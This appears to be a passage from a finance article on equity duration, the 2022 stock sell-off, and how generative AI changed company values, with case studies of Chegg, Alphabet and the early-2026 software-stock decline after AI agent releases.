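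Part of the link between duration and returns may come from the way researchers measure duration. If investors require a high return from a share, its price is low, so the next ten years of cash make up a large part of that price. The share then seems to have a short duration and tends to earn a high return, whatever the timing of its cash. *Is there an equity duration premium?* (2022) separates the timing of cash flows from the discount rate and finds no overall relation between timing and average returns. Early cash earned more in recessions and late cash more in expansions.

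Claims on dividends avoid this problem because the contract fixes the payment date. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that short-term claims on the index's dividends had higher expected returns than the index itself, and higher returns relative to their volatility. They also had betas below one, meaning they moved less than one-for-one with the market on average.

Gormsen and Lazarus (2023), in *Duration-Driven Returns*, made the comparison within individual companies, using futures on single companies' dividends from 2010 to 2019. Alpha, the return beyond what a claim's beta would justify, was about 8% a year for dividends due in one year and about 4% for those due in four. For a given payment date, alpha was almost the same for fast-growing and slow-growing companies, so the date seems to matter more than the kind of company. They use this to explain why several groups of shares, including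 cheap, highly profitable and low-risk ones, have beaten the market after adjusting for beta. The companies in all these groups get much of their cash early.

Gormsen and Lazarus suggest that near-term cash flows earn higher returns because they are riskier than their beta implies. When the pandemic began in February and March 2020, the value of near-term dividends fell by as much as 40%. Dechow, Erhard and colleagues (2021), in *Implied Equity Duration*, likewise found that shutdowns hurt short-duration shares more, because the shutdowns mainly threatened cash flows over the next few years. The 2022 sell-off was roughly the reverse, with higher interest rates hurting long-duration shares more.

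*The Short Duration Premium* (Gonçalves, 2019) offers a different explanation, based on investors who save for decades. These investors dislike falls in expected returns because their wealth will then grow more slowly. A long-duration share protects them because its price rises when the discount rate falls, while a short-duration share leaves them to reinvest early cash at the lower return. Investors may also expect too much of growing companies, as Bordalo and colleagues argue. Gormsen and Lazarus can't rule this out, because dividend claims on high-growth companies earned somewhat less than other dividend claims in their sample, though the difference was generally not statistically significant.

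### Splitting the 2022 fall

Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen attribute each change in the S&P 500 to changes in bond yields, the equity premium and expected dividends. They first use the prices of dividend claims to measure how much of the index's value comes from each future year. If year ten's dividend makes up 2% of the value, a 10% increase in it adds 0.2% to the price. If year ten and all later years make up 90% of the value, a one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate for year ten alone lowers the price by about 0.9%. Adding up these discount-rate effects across all years gives the index's duration.

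Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen observe yields after inflation for the next thirty years and use index options to estimate the equity premium for the next two years. For expected dividends, they use analysts' forecasts of earnings three years ahead and assume that dividends at every date change by the same percentage. They attribute the rest of the change in stock prices mainly to the equity premium beyond year two.

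By the end of June 2022, the S&P 500 had lost 23.8% after inflation, mainly because of higher yields. The 2008 crash had different causes. By November of that year, the index had fallen 39.5%, of which a higher equity premium contributed 23.0 percentage points and lower expected dividends 16.6.

In the second half of 2022, yields kept rising but the index ended roughly where it had started. Expected dividends had weakened a little, so the equity premium must have fallen. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen suggest several reasons why bonds fell but shares did not. Some investors may have lost faith in long bonds as protection against falling shares, since the two had just fallen together. Central banks were also reducing their bond holdings, and a British budget plan in September pushed up yields in the UK and probably elsewhere.

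The second half of 2022 was more typical than the first. Between 2005 and 2023, changes in the equity premium offset, on average, about nine-tenths of the effect of changes in yields. In the first half of 2022, they offset a smaller share.

This is good evidence that yields drove the fall in the wider market, but the split between the equity premium and expected dividends is less certain. If investors lowered their forecasts for profits in the 2030s while analysts left their three-year forecasts alone, the change would show up as a higher equity premium. A loss of confidence in distant growth could have gone unnoticed, especially if the true premium was falling at the same time. The method also covers only the S&P 500, whose companies are mostly profitable, so it leaves out the unprofitable companies that fell furthest.

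### Why shares do not always follow yields

The effect of a rise in yields on shares depends on its cause. Take Steady, the hypothetical company with a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%. If yields rise one point because savers have become less patient, its discount rate rises to 10% and its value falls by 14%. If yields rise because the whole economy will grow a point faster, Steady's growth may also rise to 4%, which would offset the higher discount rate and leave its value unchanged. Yields can also rise because investors are less afraid and want fewer safe bonds. The equity premium then falls, and shares may go up.

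Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, separate these causes using professional forecasts of long-term growth and option prices, which reflect uncertainty. They use the term "pure discounting" for the part of a change in rates that neither growth nor uncertainty explains. Across the G7 countries, changes in long-term interest rates since 1990 had no relation to changes in share valuations, but the pure-discounting part explained about 80% of the differences between countries in how valuations changed. This result rests on only seven data points, and pure discounting is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the forecasts.

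The same distinction helps explain why Dechow and colleagues found no significant relation between the returns on long-duration shares and bonds from 1962 to 1998, although they had expected the two to do badly together. Gormsen and Lazarus also find that long- and short-duration shares respond about equally to raw changes in yields, but when they isolate pure discounting, the durations of the two groups differ by more than twenty years. They estimate that the pure discounting component of yields rose after 2020, so the 2022 increase in yields was at least partly of the kind that hurts distant cash flows most.

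Economists disagree about how much shares had gained from earlier falls in interest rates. Smolyansky (2023), in *End of an era*, attributes the entire rise in American price-earnings multiples over three decades to lower risk-free rates. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, attribute only 35% of the fall in American rates to pure discounting, so most of the fall should not have raised valuations directly.

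Events after 2022 favour the smaller estimate. The ten-year yield ended 2023 where it had started, at 3.9%, yet the Nasdaq rose 43%. On 29 February 2024 the index passed its November 2021 peak, although ten-year yields after inflation were about three percentage points higher than at that peak. For a share with a duration of 20, a three-point rise in the discount rate lowers the price by 37.5%, and expected cash flows would have to rise by 60% to restore it. Profits had grown and investors had become excited about AI, but the equity premium had probably fallen too. Yields after inflation climbed steeply again in autumn 2024, and share prices kept rising (Fortune, 2024). For much of 2025 the ten-year yield was between 4.3% and 4.6% (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), higher than at the end of the sell-off.

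### Companies whose growth slowed

Some of the worst losses began before yields after inflation rose. ARK Innovation peaked in February 2021 and had lost 40% by the end of that year, while the ten-year yield after inflation was about −1% at both dates. Zoom, the video-calling company, fell 68% between October 2020 and the end of 2021, and that yield was again near −1% at both dates. Zoom's revenue growth slowed from 326% in the first year of the pandemic to 55% the next year and 7% the year after, as people went back to meeting in person. Its shares lost another 63% in 2022, and higher rates can hardly have been the only reason.

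Single-day falls are easier to interpret because yields usually move little in a day. On 20 April 2022, Netflix shares fell 35% after the company reported losing 200,000 subscribers in a quarter when it had forecast a gain of 2.5 million. Ten-year yields fell slightly that day. In February, shares in Meta, which owns Facebook, had fallen 26% in a day after it forecast slower revenue growth. Meta's free cash flow roughly halved in 2022 and its shares fell 64%. In 2023, its cash flow recovered and its shares nearly tripled, although the ten-year yield ended the year no lower than it started.

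Losses from higher rates and disappointing growth also compound. If ARK's holdings had a duration of 30, a two-percentage-point rise in the discount rate would have cut their value by about 38%. For the fund to lose 67%, lower expected cash flows or a higher equity premium would have had to cut the remaining value by 47%.

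## Chegg and Alphabet after the release of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, near the bottom of that year's sell-off in technology shares, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays, explain calculus and draft computer code. Such a chatbot could affect a company's value in two ways. A company has labour exposure if a chatbot might do some of its staff's writing, coding or question answering for less money. It has product exposure if its customers might use a chatbot instead of buying the company's writing, code or answers. Investors feared product exposure at Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, and at Alphabet, the owner of Google. In early 2026 they feared it at software companies too.

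### Cheaper work and lost customers

Suppose a company has revenue of 100, spends 40 on staff and 40 on everything else, and keeps 20 as profit. If AI lowers its wage bill by a tenth, profit rises by 20%, to 24. If AI instead reduces its revenue by a tenth and its costs stay the same, profit halves. A 4% loss of revenue would cancel the saving on wages. The company may also not keep that saving, because if its competitors all cut their wage bills too, they may all end up charging lower prices.

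Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured labour exposure across American listed companies. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, score 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database that breaks occupations down into tasks. A task counted as exposed if a worker with tools like ChatGPT could do it at least twice as fast without loss of quality. According to a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, 14% of the tasks were directly exposed, meaning the chatbot alone was enough, and 22% were indirectly exposed, meaning they needed extra software built on top of it.

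The researchers averaged the task scores for each occupation, then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. To build a test portfolio, they bought shares in the most exposed group and sold short shares in the least exposed group. Short selling makes money when the shares fall, so the effects of market-wide moves on the two positions largely cancel out.

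The portfolio gained 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the end of March 2023 it had gained more than 9%. For Steady, the hypothetical company with a 9% discount rate and 3% growth, a 5% gain in value is equivalent to either 5% more cash every year or about 0.3 percentage points more long-run growth.

Companies with exposed staff often sell AI products as well, so the gain might have come from those products. In a revision of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) compared companies within the same industry, left out the technology sector, and controlled for four measures of product exposure. Labour exposure still predicted higher returns. But the four measures, which include a Goldman Sachs list of AI beneficiaries, mostly identify companies that develop or sell AI, and none was designed to identify companies whose customers might leave.

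The revision also examines the source of the savings. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with 8% fewer job postings after ChatGPT's release. The decline was larger where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, and companies whose exposure came entirely from core tasks had a 75% larger share-price response. Companies with a lot of their own data also gained more, which may explain why investors did not expect new competitors to take all the benefit. Dessaint (2025), discussing a 2025 version of the paper, reported that analysts had raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, which is consistent with the benefit coming from lower costs.

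The share-price evidence comes from a single two-week period, which is its main weakness. Anything else that favoured companies with many office workers in December 2022 could have produced the same gain. The researchers adjusted for the market and other common influences on returns, and the gain did not reverse afterwards. Both facts make a coincidence less likely but don't rule one out.

Some shares can also fall sharply even when the average gain is positive. In the 2023 version, finance and transport shares did badly overall after the release, and more exposed property companies did worse than less exposed ones. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected new firms to displace some established ones. A measure based on staff can't identify the displaced firms in advance. At a company that sells answers, AI could often do the same tasks for customers as for staff.

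Product losses can also come sooner than labour savings. In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the researchers distinguished between theoretical exposure to AI, actual adoption and economic value. A company has to adopt the technology and reorganise its work before it saves on labour, but its customers can leave after trying a free website.

### Chegg: the loss arrived

Chegg charged students about $16 a month for worked textbook solutions and experts' answers to their questions. Its shares peaked at about $113 in February 2021, when universities were teaching online, and lost half their value in one day that November after enrolments disappointed. They fell from about $30 when ChatGPT appeared to $25 by the end of 2022, a drop of about 15% in a month when the Nasdaq lost 9%.

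On 1 May 2023, Chegg reported quarterly revenue slightly above expectations. But its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was slowing growth in new customers. The next day the shares fell 48%, from $17.60 to $9.08.

Chegg forecast revenue for the next quarter only about 9% below what analysts had expected, and gave no forecast for the full year. If a 9% loss of revenue were permanent and costs stayed the same, profit at the example company with a 20% profit margin would fall by 45%. If the company could cut costs in line with revenue, profit would fall by only 9%, and investors would have to expect much larger losses later to justify a 48% fall in the share price.

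Even at $9.08 a share, investors expected too much of Chegg. The company was worth about $1.1 billion, roughly seven times its 2022 free cash flow, and its cash roughly equalled its debts. At a 10% discount rate, that price implied that free cash flow would shrink by about 4% a year for ever. Revenue fell faster than that, by 7% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025.

| | Subscribers in first quarter | Revenue for the year | Job cuts announced | Share price at year end |
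|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.4 million | $767 million | – | $25.27 |
| 2023 | 5.1 million | $716 million | about 80 | $11.36 |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | $618 million | 760 | $1.61 |
| 2025 | 3.2 million | about $375 million | 636 | about $1 |

The workforce shrank from about 2,000 in mid-2023 to fewer than 500 after the last of these cuts, in October 2025. Revenue kept falling in 2026 and was down 51% in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026), and down 40% in the third, to $46.5 million. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) linked the latest decline to weaker site traffic, which was reducing subscriptions. The shares closed at $1.01 on 30 June 2026, 89% below their price at the end of the 48% fall.

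The damage to Chegg's business took a long time to appear in its accounts. Revenue fell only 7% in 2023, so at the end of that year the May sell-off could easily have looked like panic. Quarterly revenue did not fall to half its 2023 level until the third quarter of 2025.

ChatGPT was probably not the only cause of Chegg's decline. In 2024 Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results for users across America. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, arguing that these answers kept students from visiting its site. Later that year, Chegg told investors that lower traffic had reduced both subscriptions and advertising revenue. Its revenue fell most steeply after AI Overviews spread, which is consistent with its argument. But chatbots were also getting much better at mathematics and science, so it is impossible to tell from the revenue figures how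 many students never reached Chegg and how many no longer needed it. In both cases AI reduced Chegg's sales, and the company cut staff costs mostly to keep up with the fall in revenue.

The cuts kept some cash coming in. *Chegg Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Bannon, 2026) reports that Chegg generated $6.4 million of free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. But Jefferies' idea of running a declining software company for cash depends on a slow decline. At a 10% discount rate, a business whose cash flow shrinks by 40% a year is worth only twice next year's cash flow.

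Shares of other education companies also fell after Chegg's announcement, but investors judged the threat to those companies less accurately. Pearson, a British publisher that also runs exams, fell about 15% the same day but had recovered the loss by the end of the year.

### Alphabet: growing revenue and vanishing free cash flow

Google introduced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7%, a loss of about $100 billion.

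The mistake cost Google no revenue, but investors took it as evidence that Google was behind in a technology that might replace its main product. For a company like Steady, a fall of that size corresponds to growth that is permanently half a percentage point lower. Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day before, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *Financial Times* that the gross margin on search would now fall permanently. Google could therefore keep all its users and still earn less from each search.

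For almost three years, that did not show in the figures.

| | Search revenue | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Share price at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162 billion | $31 billion | $60 billion | $88 |
| 2023 | $175 billion | $32 billion | $69 billion | $140 |
| 2024 | $198 billion | $53 billion | $73 billion | $189 |
| 2025 | about $225 billion | $91 billion | $73 billion | $313 |

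Investors remained doubtful for much of that time. On 7 May 2025, Alphabet's shares fell another 7% after an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined for the first time. The shares then traded at about 16 times expected profits, compared with about 21 for the S&P 500 and nearly 30 for Microsoft.

Investors could have given Alphabet that low multiple while still thinking search would probably survive. Suppose Alphabet deserved a multiple of 21 if search survived and 8 if chatbots replaced it. A multiple of 16 would then imply a little under a 40% chance of replacement. Search revenue grew instead, but one good outcome doesn't prove the estimate was wrong.

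Some of the discount came from an antitrust case rather than AI. A court had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the government wanted to force it to sell its Chrome browser. When the judge refused to order the sale in September 2025, Alphabet's shares rose 9% in a day.

Google told investors in autumn 2025 that AI features were adding searches instead of replacing them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported search growth of 17% for the last quarter of the year.

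A year later, the argument was harder to make. *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Yet the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave several reasons for the slowdown, including greater use of AI Mode, a conversational version of search that earns less than ordinary search.

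On 29 October, the day after these results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, put the loss at $482 billion and called the day the shares' worst since the company listed in 2004.

Google did not disclose how much revenue AI Mode had cost it, but made-up figures show how the effect works. Suppose an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one, and AI Mode's share of searches rises from 10% to 20% in a year. Average revenue per search falls by about 5%. If the share then stops rising, revenue growth recovers, but revenue stays below what it would have been. If all searches move to AI Mode and the gap in earnings remains, revenue per search falls to half its level before AI Mode. The loss is temporary only if Google finds a way to earn as much from AI Mode searches as from ordinary ones.

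Forrester (2026) argued in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that all but one of Google's explanations for the slowdown were temporary, and that use of AI Mode was growing faster than its earnings. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Marketplace that investors had overreacted, because Google had usually found ways to make money from new abilities (*Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today*, 2026).

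Alphabet reported weak earnings as well as bad news about search. Total revenue was just 0.3% below analysts' expectations, but *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reported earnings of $2.12 a share against forecasts of about $3.01. Losses on investments in other companies reduced earnings by 55 cents a share. Without those losses, earnings would still have been 11% below the forecast. If a shortfall of that size lasted, it would account for most of the fall in the share price without any change in long-run growth.

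Investors also worried about Alphabet's spending. According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), the company's operations generated $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Free cash flow was therefore −$9.1 billion, after −$5.9 billion in the second quarter. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, more than six times as much as in 2022, and to increase spending again in 2027.

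If this investment earned 5% a year for ever and investors required 10%, each dollar spent would be worth 50 cents. Nearly five years of spending at the 2026 rate would then destroy as much value as Alphabet lost on 29 October. Early results from Alphabet's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, were much better than in this scenario, though profits at the start of a boom are weak evidence of returns over the life of a data centre. Cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion.

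Alphabet's share price at the end of that day was 2.8 times what it had been when ChatGPT was released. Search supplied half of the company's revenue, down from 56% in the third quarter of 2024, as Axios reported. A new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had just taken first place in an independent ranking. On 30 November 2026 the shares gained about 7% as Google caught up with its AI rivals, according to *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026), a German market report. Four years after ChatGPT's release, Google's search revenue had not fallen as feared, but the company was earning less per search and spending very large sums to keep up.

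### What investors could have known in early 2023

Alphabet did better than Chegg, which is easy to explain in hindsight. Some of the differences between the companies were already public when Alphabet's shares fell in February 2023 and Chegg's fell in May.

| | Chegg | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot could replace | Most of the product | Some searches, many of them without advertising |
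| What kept customers from leaving | A monthly subscription they could cancel | Habit, and Google's place as the default search engine |
| AI capability | Relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 | Its own models, chips and researchers |
| Free cash flow in 2022 | A little over $150 million | $60 billion |

Investors could best judge the threat to each company by how much of its product a chatbot could replace. Students could get homework problems explained by ChatGPT for free instead of paying Chegg. Early versions often made mistakes in mathematics, so investors also had to predict that they would improve. Google faced a more limited threat, because many of the questions people ask a chatbot had never earned Google anything. In 2020, Google reported that about 80% of searches showed no ads at the top of the page. Searches for hotels or car insurance are far more valuable to advertisers than questions about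 the causes of the First World War.

Switching costs would have been less helpful, because changing search engines takes a few seconds and is less trouble than cancelling a subscription. Habit and contracts protected Google, which paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. Rosensweig's remark about new customers was more serious than it may have sounded, because students graduate and Chegg had to keep replacing them. If a service has 100 subscribers and loses half of them each year, it needs 50 new ones to stay the same size. If only 40 join each year, it has 90 subscribers after one year and eventually 80, even if existing customers are no more likely to leave than before.

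Investors knew Google had AI expertise but doubted it could turn that expertise into products. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but OpenAI released the popular chatbot first. Google also had reason to hesitate, since a good chatbot would compete with its search advertisements. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was now "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise somebody else would. Chegg had announced a tutoring service built on GPT-4 two weeks before its shares collapsed, but students could use GPT-4 directly.

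After a poor start, Alphabet had enough cash to lose money on AI searches for years while it improved its models and looked for ways to sell advertisements beside the answers. Chegg held more than $1 billion in cash and investments, but owed about as much to bondholders. It also relied on Google to send it students, so it was exposed to both ChatGPT and Google's response to it.

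## Software stocks, January to April 2026

By 9 April 2026, the S&P 500 software and services index had lost nearly 26% of its value since the start of the year, although there was little sign of large customers giving up their software. Companies that sell software to other businesses had seemed safer than Chegg, which sold homework answers that a chatbot gave away, because a chatbot can explain payroll tax but can't run a payroll. Investors became less sure of this in early 2026, when AI developers were selling agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as finding files, analysing the figures in them and writing a report.

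### From Cowork to Mythos

On 12 January Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, launched Cowork, a product for office work. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) explains that users give Claude access to a folder on their computer, where it plans and carries out tasks by reading, editing and creating files. On 30 January Anthropic released eleven plug-ins that adapted Cowork to particular jobs. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* lists among them plug-ins for legal review, sales, financial analysis, customer support and making more plug-ins.

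Companies that sell information to professionals had some of the worst early losses. On 3 February Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, fell 18% to its lowest close since June 2021, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. RELX and Wolters Kluwer, two European publishers with similar businesses, also fell by double digits. The next day an index of Indian software exporters, which write and maintain programs for foreign companies, fell 6%. The Star's *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) called it the index's worst session in nearly six years.

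On 5 February RELX regained 5.2% in European trading, but Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that could run several agents at once and that the company recommended for financial research. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reports that FactSet, a seller of financial data, fell 10%, and that S&P Global and Moody's also fell sharply. Thomson Reuters lost another 5.6% that day despite raising its dividend. Software shares rose on 6 February, but the recovery didn't last.

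On 23 February, Anthropic published a blog post about using its tools to modernise programs written in COBOL, the old language that runs on IBM's mainframe computers, and IBM's shares fell 13%. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (2026) reported that this was their worst day since October 2000. Investors had another reason to worry that morning, because an essay Citrini Research had published the night before, describing a hypothetical near future in which AI greatly changes the economy, had spread widely.

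Software stocks fell again in April, after Anthropic announced that it would let only about 40 companies use its new model, Claude Mythos, because the model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software index fell 3.1% on 9 April (Chauhan and Carew, 2026, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears*), and the security company Zscaler fell 8.6%. Investors apparently worried that AI would compete with security companies, even though news of so many flaws might have been expected to increase demand for security products.

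### Why the reported losses differ

Estimates of the losses in news reports range from $800 billion to $2 trillion, mainly because they cover different companies and dates.

| Measure | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 software and services index | Five sessions to 3 February | Nearly 13% |
| Same index | October peak to 3 February | 26% |
| Same index | Six sessions to 4 February | More than $800 billion |
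| Same index | Seven sessions to 5 February | About $1 trillion |
| S&P North American software index | Start of 2026 to 6 February | More than 20% |
| Companies in the IGV software fund | September peak to early February | 32%, about $2 trillion |
| S&P 500 software and services index | Start of 2026 to 9 April | Nearly 26% |

The $1 trillion figure from Reuters reporters Singh and Ahmed covers seven trading days. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) gives a $2 trillion figure, which matches the longer fall from the autumn peak. IGV itself held only about $6 billion, so the $2 trillion refers to the value of the companies it tracks. Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion, so it has a large effect on any dollar total. Its 5% fall on 5 February alone removed roughly $150 billion.

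The dates also affect how much of the fall can be blamed on Anthropic. The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reports that the index was 26% below its October peak on 3 February, after losing 13% in five sessions, so it must already have been about 15% below the peak before those sessions began. The losing streak started on 28 January, and two of its sessions came before the plug-ins existed. ServiceNow and other companies were reporting results that week.

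A 26% loss by 9 April is also consistent with the 17% loss GMT Eight reported for the first four months of the year, because software shares had begun to recover by the end of April.

### How agents could reduce a software company's value

Most business software companies charge by the seat, or per employee who uses the product. Their revenue grows when customers hire more people and shrinks if AI agents let customers manage with fewer. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026), by the consulting firm Bain, gives the example of a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and has an agent do the rest of the work. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet.) That customer keeps the product, so a count of lost customers would not show the change.

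Seats matter because software companies lose some business every year. Bain put gross retention, the share of last year's revenue that existing customers renew, at around 90% or better. At 90%, a company that finds no new customers needs the remaining ones to spend 11% more to keep revenue level. Much of that extra spending used to come from added seats. If customers stop adding seats, a company can go from growth to decline without losing customers any faster than before.

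A customer might also build its own software, now that AI can write much of the code. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) cites Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced Salesforce and Workday with its own AI-assisted systems. But a company that builds its own software must also maintain it. Suppose a licence costs $500,000 a year, and a replacement would cost $2 million to write and $400,000 a year to maintain. Spread over five years at a 10% required return, the $2 million comes to about $528,000 a year, which brings the yearly total to $928,000. If AI cuts the writing cost by 80%, the total is still about $506,000 a year, so building would save money only if maintenance also became cheaper.

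Cheaper programming may help new rivals more than it helps customers. A start-up can spread the cost of maintenance over many buyers and undercut the established company. AI developers can also enter the market. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) noted that many sellers of legal AI build their products on models such as Claude, so Anthropic's legal plug-in put them in competition with their own supplier.

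Companies that keep their customers may still earn less from each one. Serving an extra user of ordinary software costs the seller very little, but every request to an AI model uses computing power. If customers expect AI features at no extra charge, the seller pays for the computing out of its profit.

Each of these changes affects a different part of the valuation. A hypothetical software company will have revenue of 100 and free cash flow of 30 next year. With a discount rate of 9% and long-run growth of 3%, it is worth 30/(0.09 − 0.03), or 500. The table changes one input at a time and ignores tax.

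| Change | Term affected | Value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cut seats by 10%, and the company saves a fifth of the lost revenue in costs | Cash flow | 367 | 27% |
| Customers stop adding seats, which takes a point off growth | Long-run growth | 429 | 14% |
| An extra 2% of remaining business leaves each year for customers' own tools | Yearly loss, and so long-run growth | 372 | 26% |
| New rivals force a 5% price cut | Cash flow | 417 | 17% |
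| Computing takes 5% of revenue | Cash flow | 417 | 17% |
| Investors require one point more | Discount rate | 429 | 14% |

Rivals would also lower the return on new investment, as in Greenwald's story of the toaster, so they could do more damage than the price cut in the table shows. The threats can also combine. If growth is one percentage point lower and computing costs are 5% of revenue, the value falls by 29%, more than the index lost by 9 April.

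Software companies could protect themselves by changing what they charge for. AI services often charge by use, according to CFOtech, so a customer's bill can rise even as its workforce shrinks. Dubach reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that the market for application software will grow 13% a year to $780 billion by 2030, with agents making up over 60% of the total. If that growth starts from 2025, the market was then about $420 billion, and everything other than agents would be worth at most $312 billion in 2030. Even on this optimistic forecast, the traditional business would shrink by about a quarter, and established companies would need to win a good part of the agent market to make up for it.

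Evidence that agents were reducing hiring came later in the year. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Agents' share of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 53.9% in April 2026. The paper measured each American company's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with the growth of agent use. After Anthropic released a more capable coding agent in September 2025, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The difference was concentrated in less senior jobs.

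Slower hiring is a concern for companies that charge by the seat, but the effect is modest. Suppose a customer normally hires the equivalent of a fifth of its staff each year. If it hires 5% fewer people and departures continue at the usual rate, its workforce ends the year about 1% smaller than it would have been. That is much less than Bain's 10% drop, from 500 seats to 450, though a shortfall of 1% a year would reach 10% within about a decade.

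### Multiples fell while forecasts held

Dubach reported that the software sector's earnings were on course to grow 17% in 2026. If expected profits rose at that rate from January, they were about 4% higher by 9 April. Prices were 26% lower, so the forward multiple (price divided by expected profit) would have fallen by about 29% (0.74/1.04 = 0.71). Even if forecasts had not risen, the multiple would have fallen by 26%.

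Near-term profits could explain the drop only if investors privately expected them to be about a quarter lower than analysts did. A much smaller change in expectations about the distant future could also explain it. By Goldman's estimates for high-growth companies, a cut of one percentage point in long-run growth would have been enough, and nobody could have detected it in several years of accounts.

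Historical evidence partly supports investors who treated that change as possible. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology that companies describe in their annual reports with other firms' patents. Companies more exposed to rivals' inventions had significant declines in profit, along with lower revenue and employment. The measure covers innovation in general, so investors can't use it to estimate how much business AI agents would take from a software company.

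### Which companies' shares fell

*The US market's take on AI disruption* (Barnes and Raghavan, 2026) compares the performance of 43 sectors of the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, from 3 to 5 February. The index lost 2.5%. The worst-performing sectors included software, finance, real estate, media and medical services, all of which employ many people to process information. Barnes and Raghavan caution that companies were also reporting earnings that week and that three days is a very short period.

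Green, Li and Papanikolaou measured the threat more directly, by how easily a company can deliver its product digitally. Companies with more digitally deliverable products underperformed around the launch of the Cowork plug-ins, according to a summary of the result by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues. The comparison is a good test of whether investors sold companies because of what they make, but it relies on a single event. Digital delivery is also an imperfect measure of the threat, because companies can deliver both accounting software and films digitally, but an office agent threatens only the software. Digital companies also tend to have more distant cash flows, so a higher discount rate could have caused some of the underperformance.

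Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked at many releases instead of one. They used OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, and combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI use. A company's AI beta is how much its shares tend to move with that measure. The researchers sorted companies into five groups by AI beta and compared the later returns of the highest and lowest groups.

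| Comparison | Return of the highest group minus the lowest |
|---|---|
| All weeks | 0.60% a week |
| Weeks without a major model release | 0.34% a week |
| After removing industry differences | 0.54% a week |
| After allowing for the movements of chip shares | 0.35% a week |
| Five days around a release by a leading developer | 1.7% |

The gap remains after Borri and colleagues control for chip shares, so the boom in companies that supply AI doesn't fully explain it. A gap of 0.60% a week compounds to about 37% a year, and investors are unlikely to require that much extra return for holding one group of ordinary shares over another. More likely, they kept revising their beliefs about who would gain from AI, which the researchers say is consistent with their results. The gap also appears outside the weeks when new models were released, which suggests that investors learned from other news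 too.

The result is less useful for identifying threatened software companies, because a low AI beta might belong to a company that will lose customers to AI or to one that has little to do with AI. OpenRouter's users are also more technical than most, and the data cover just over two years, a short and unusual period. In February, the software index lost 13% in five sessions, many times the usual 1.7% gap between winners and losers around a model release. Either the plug-ins changed investors' beliefs far more than a typical model did, or other forces added to the fall.

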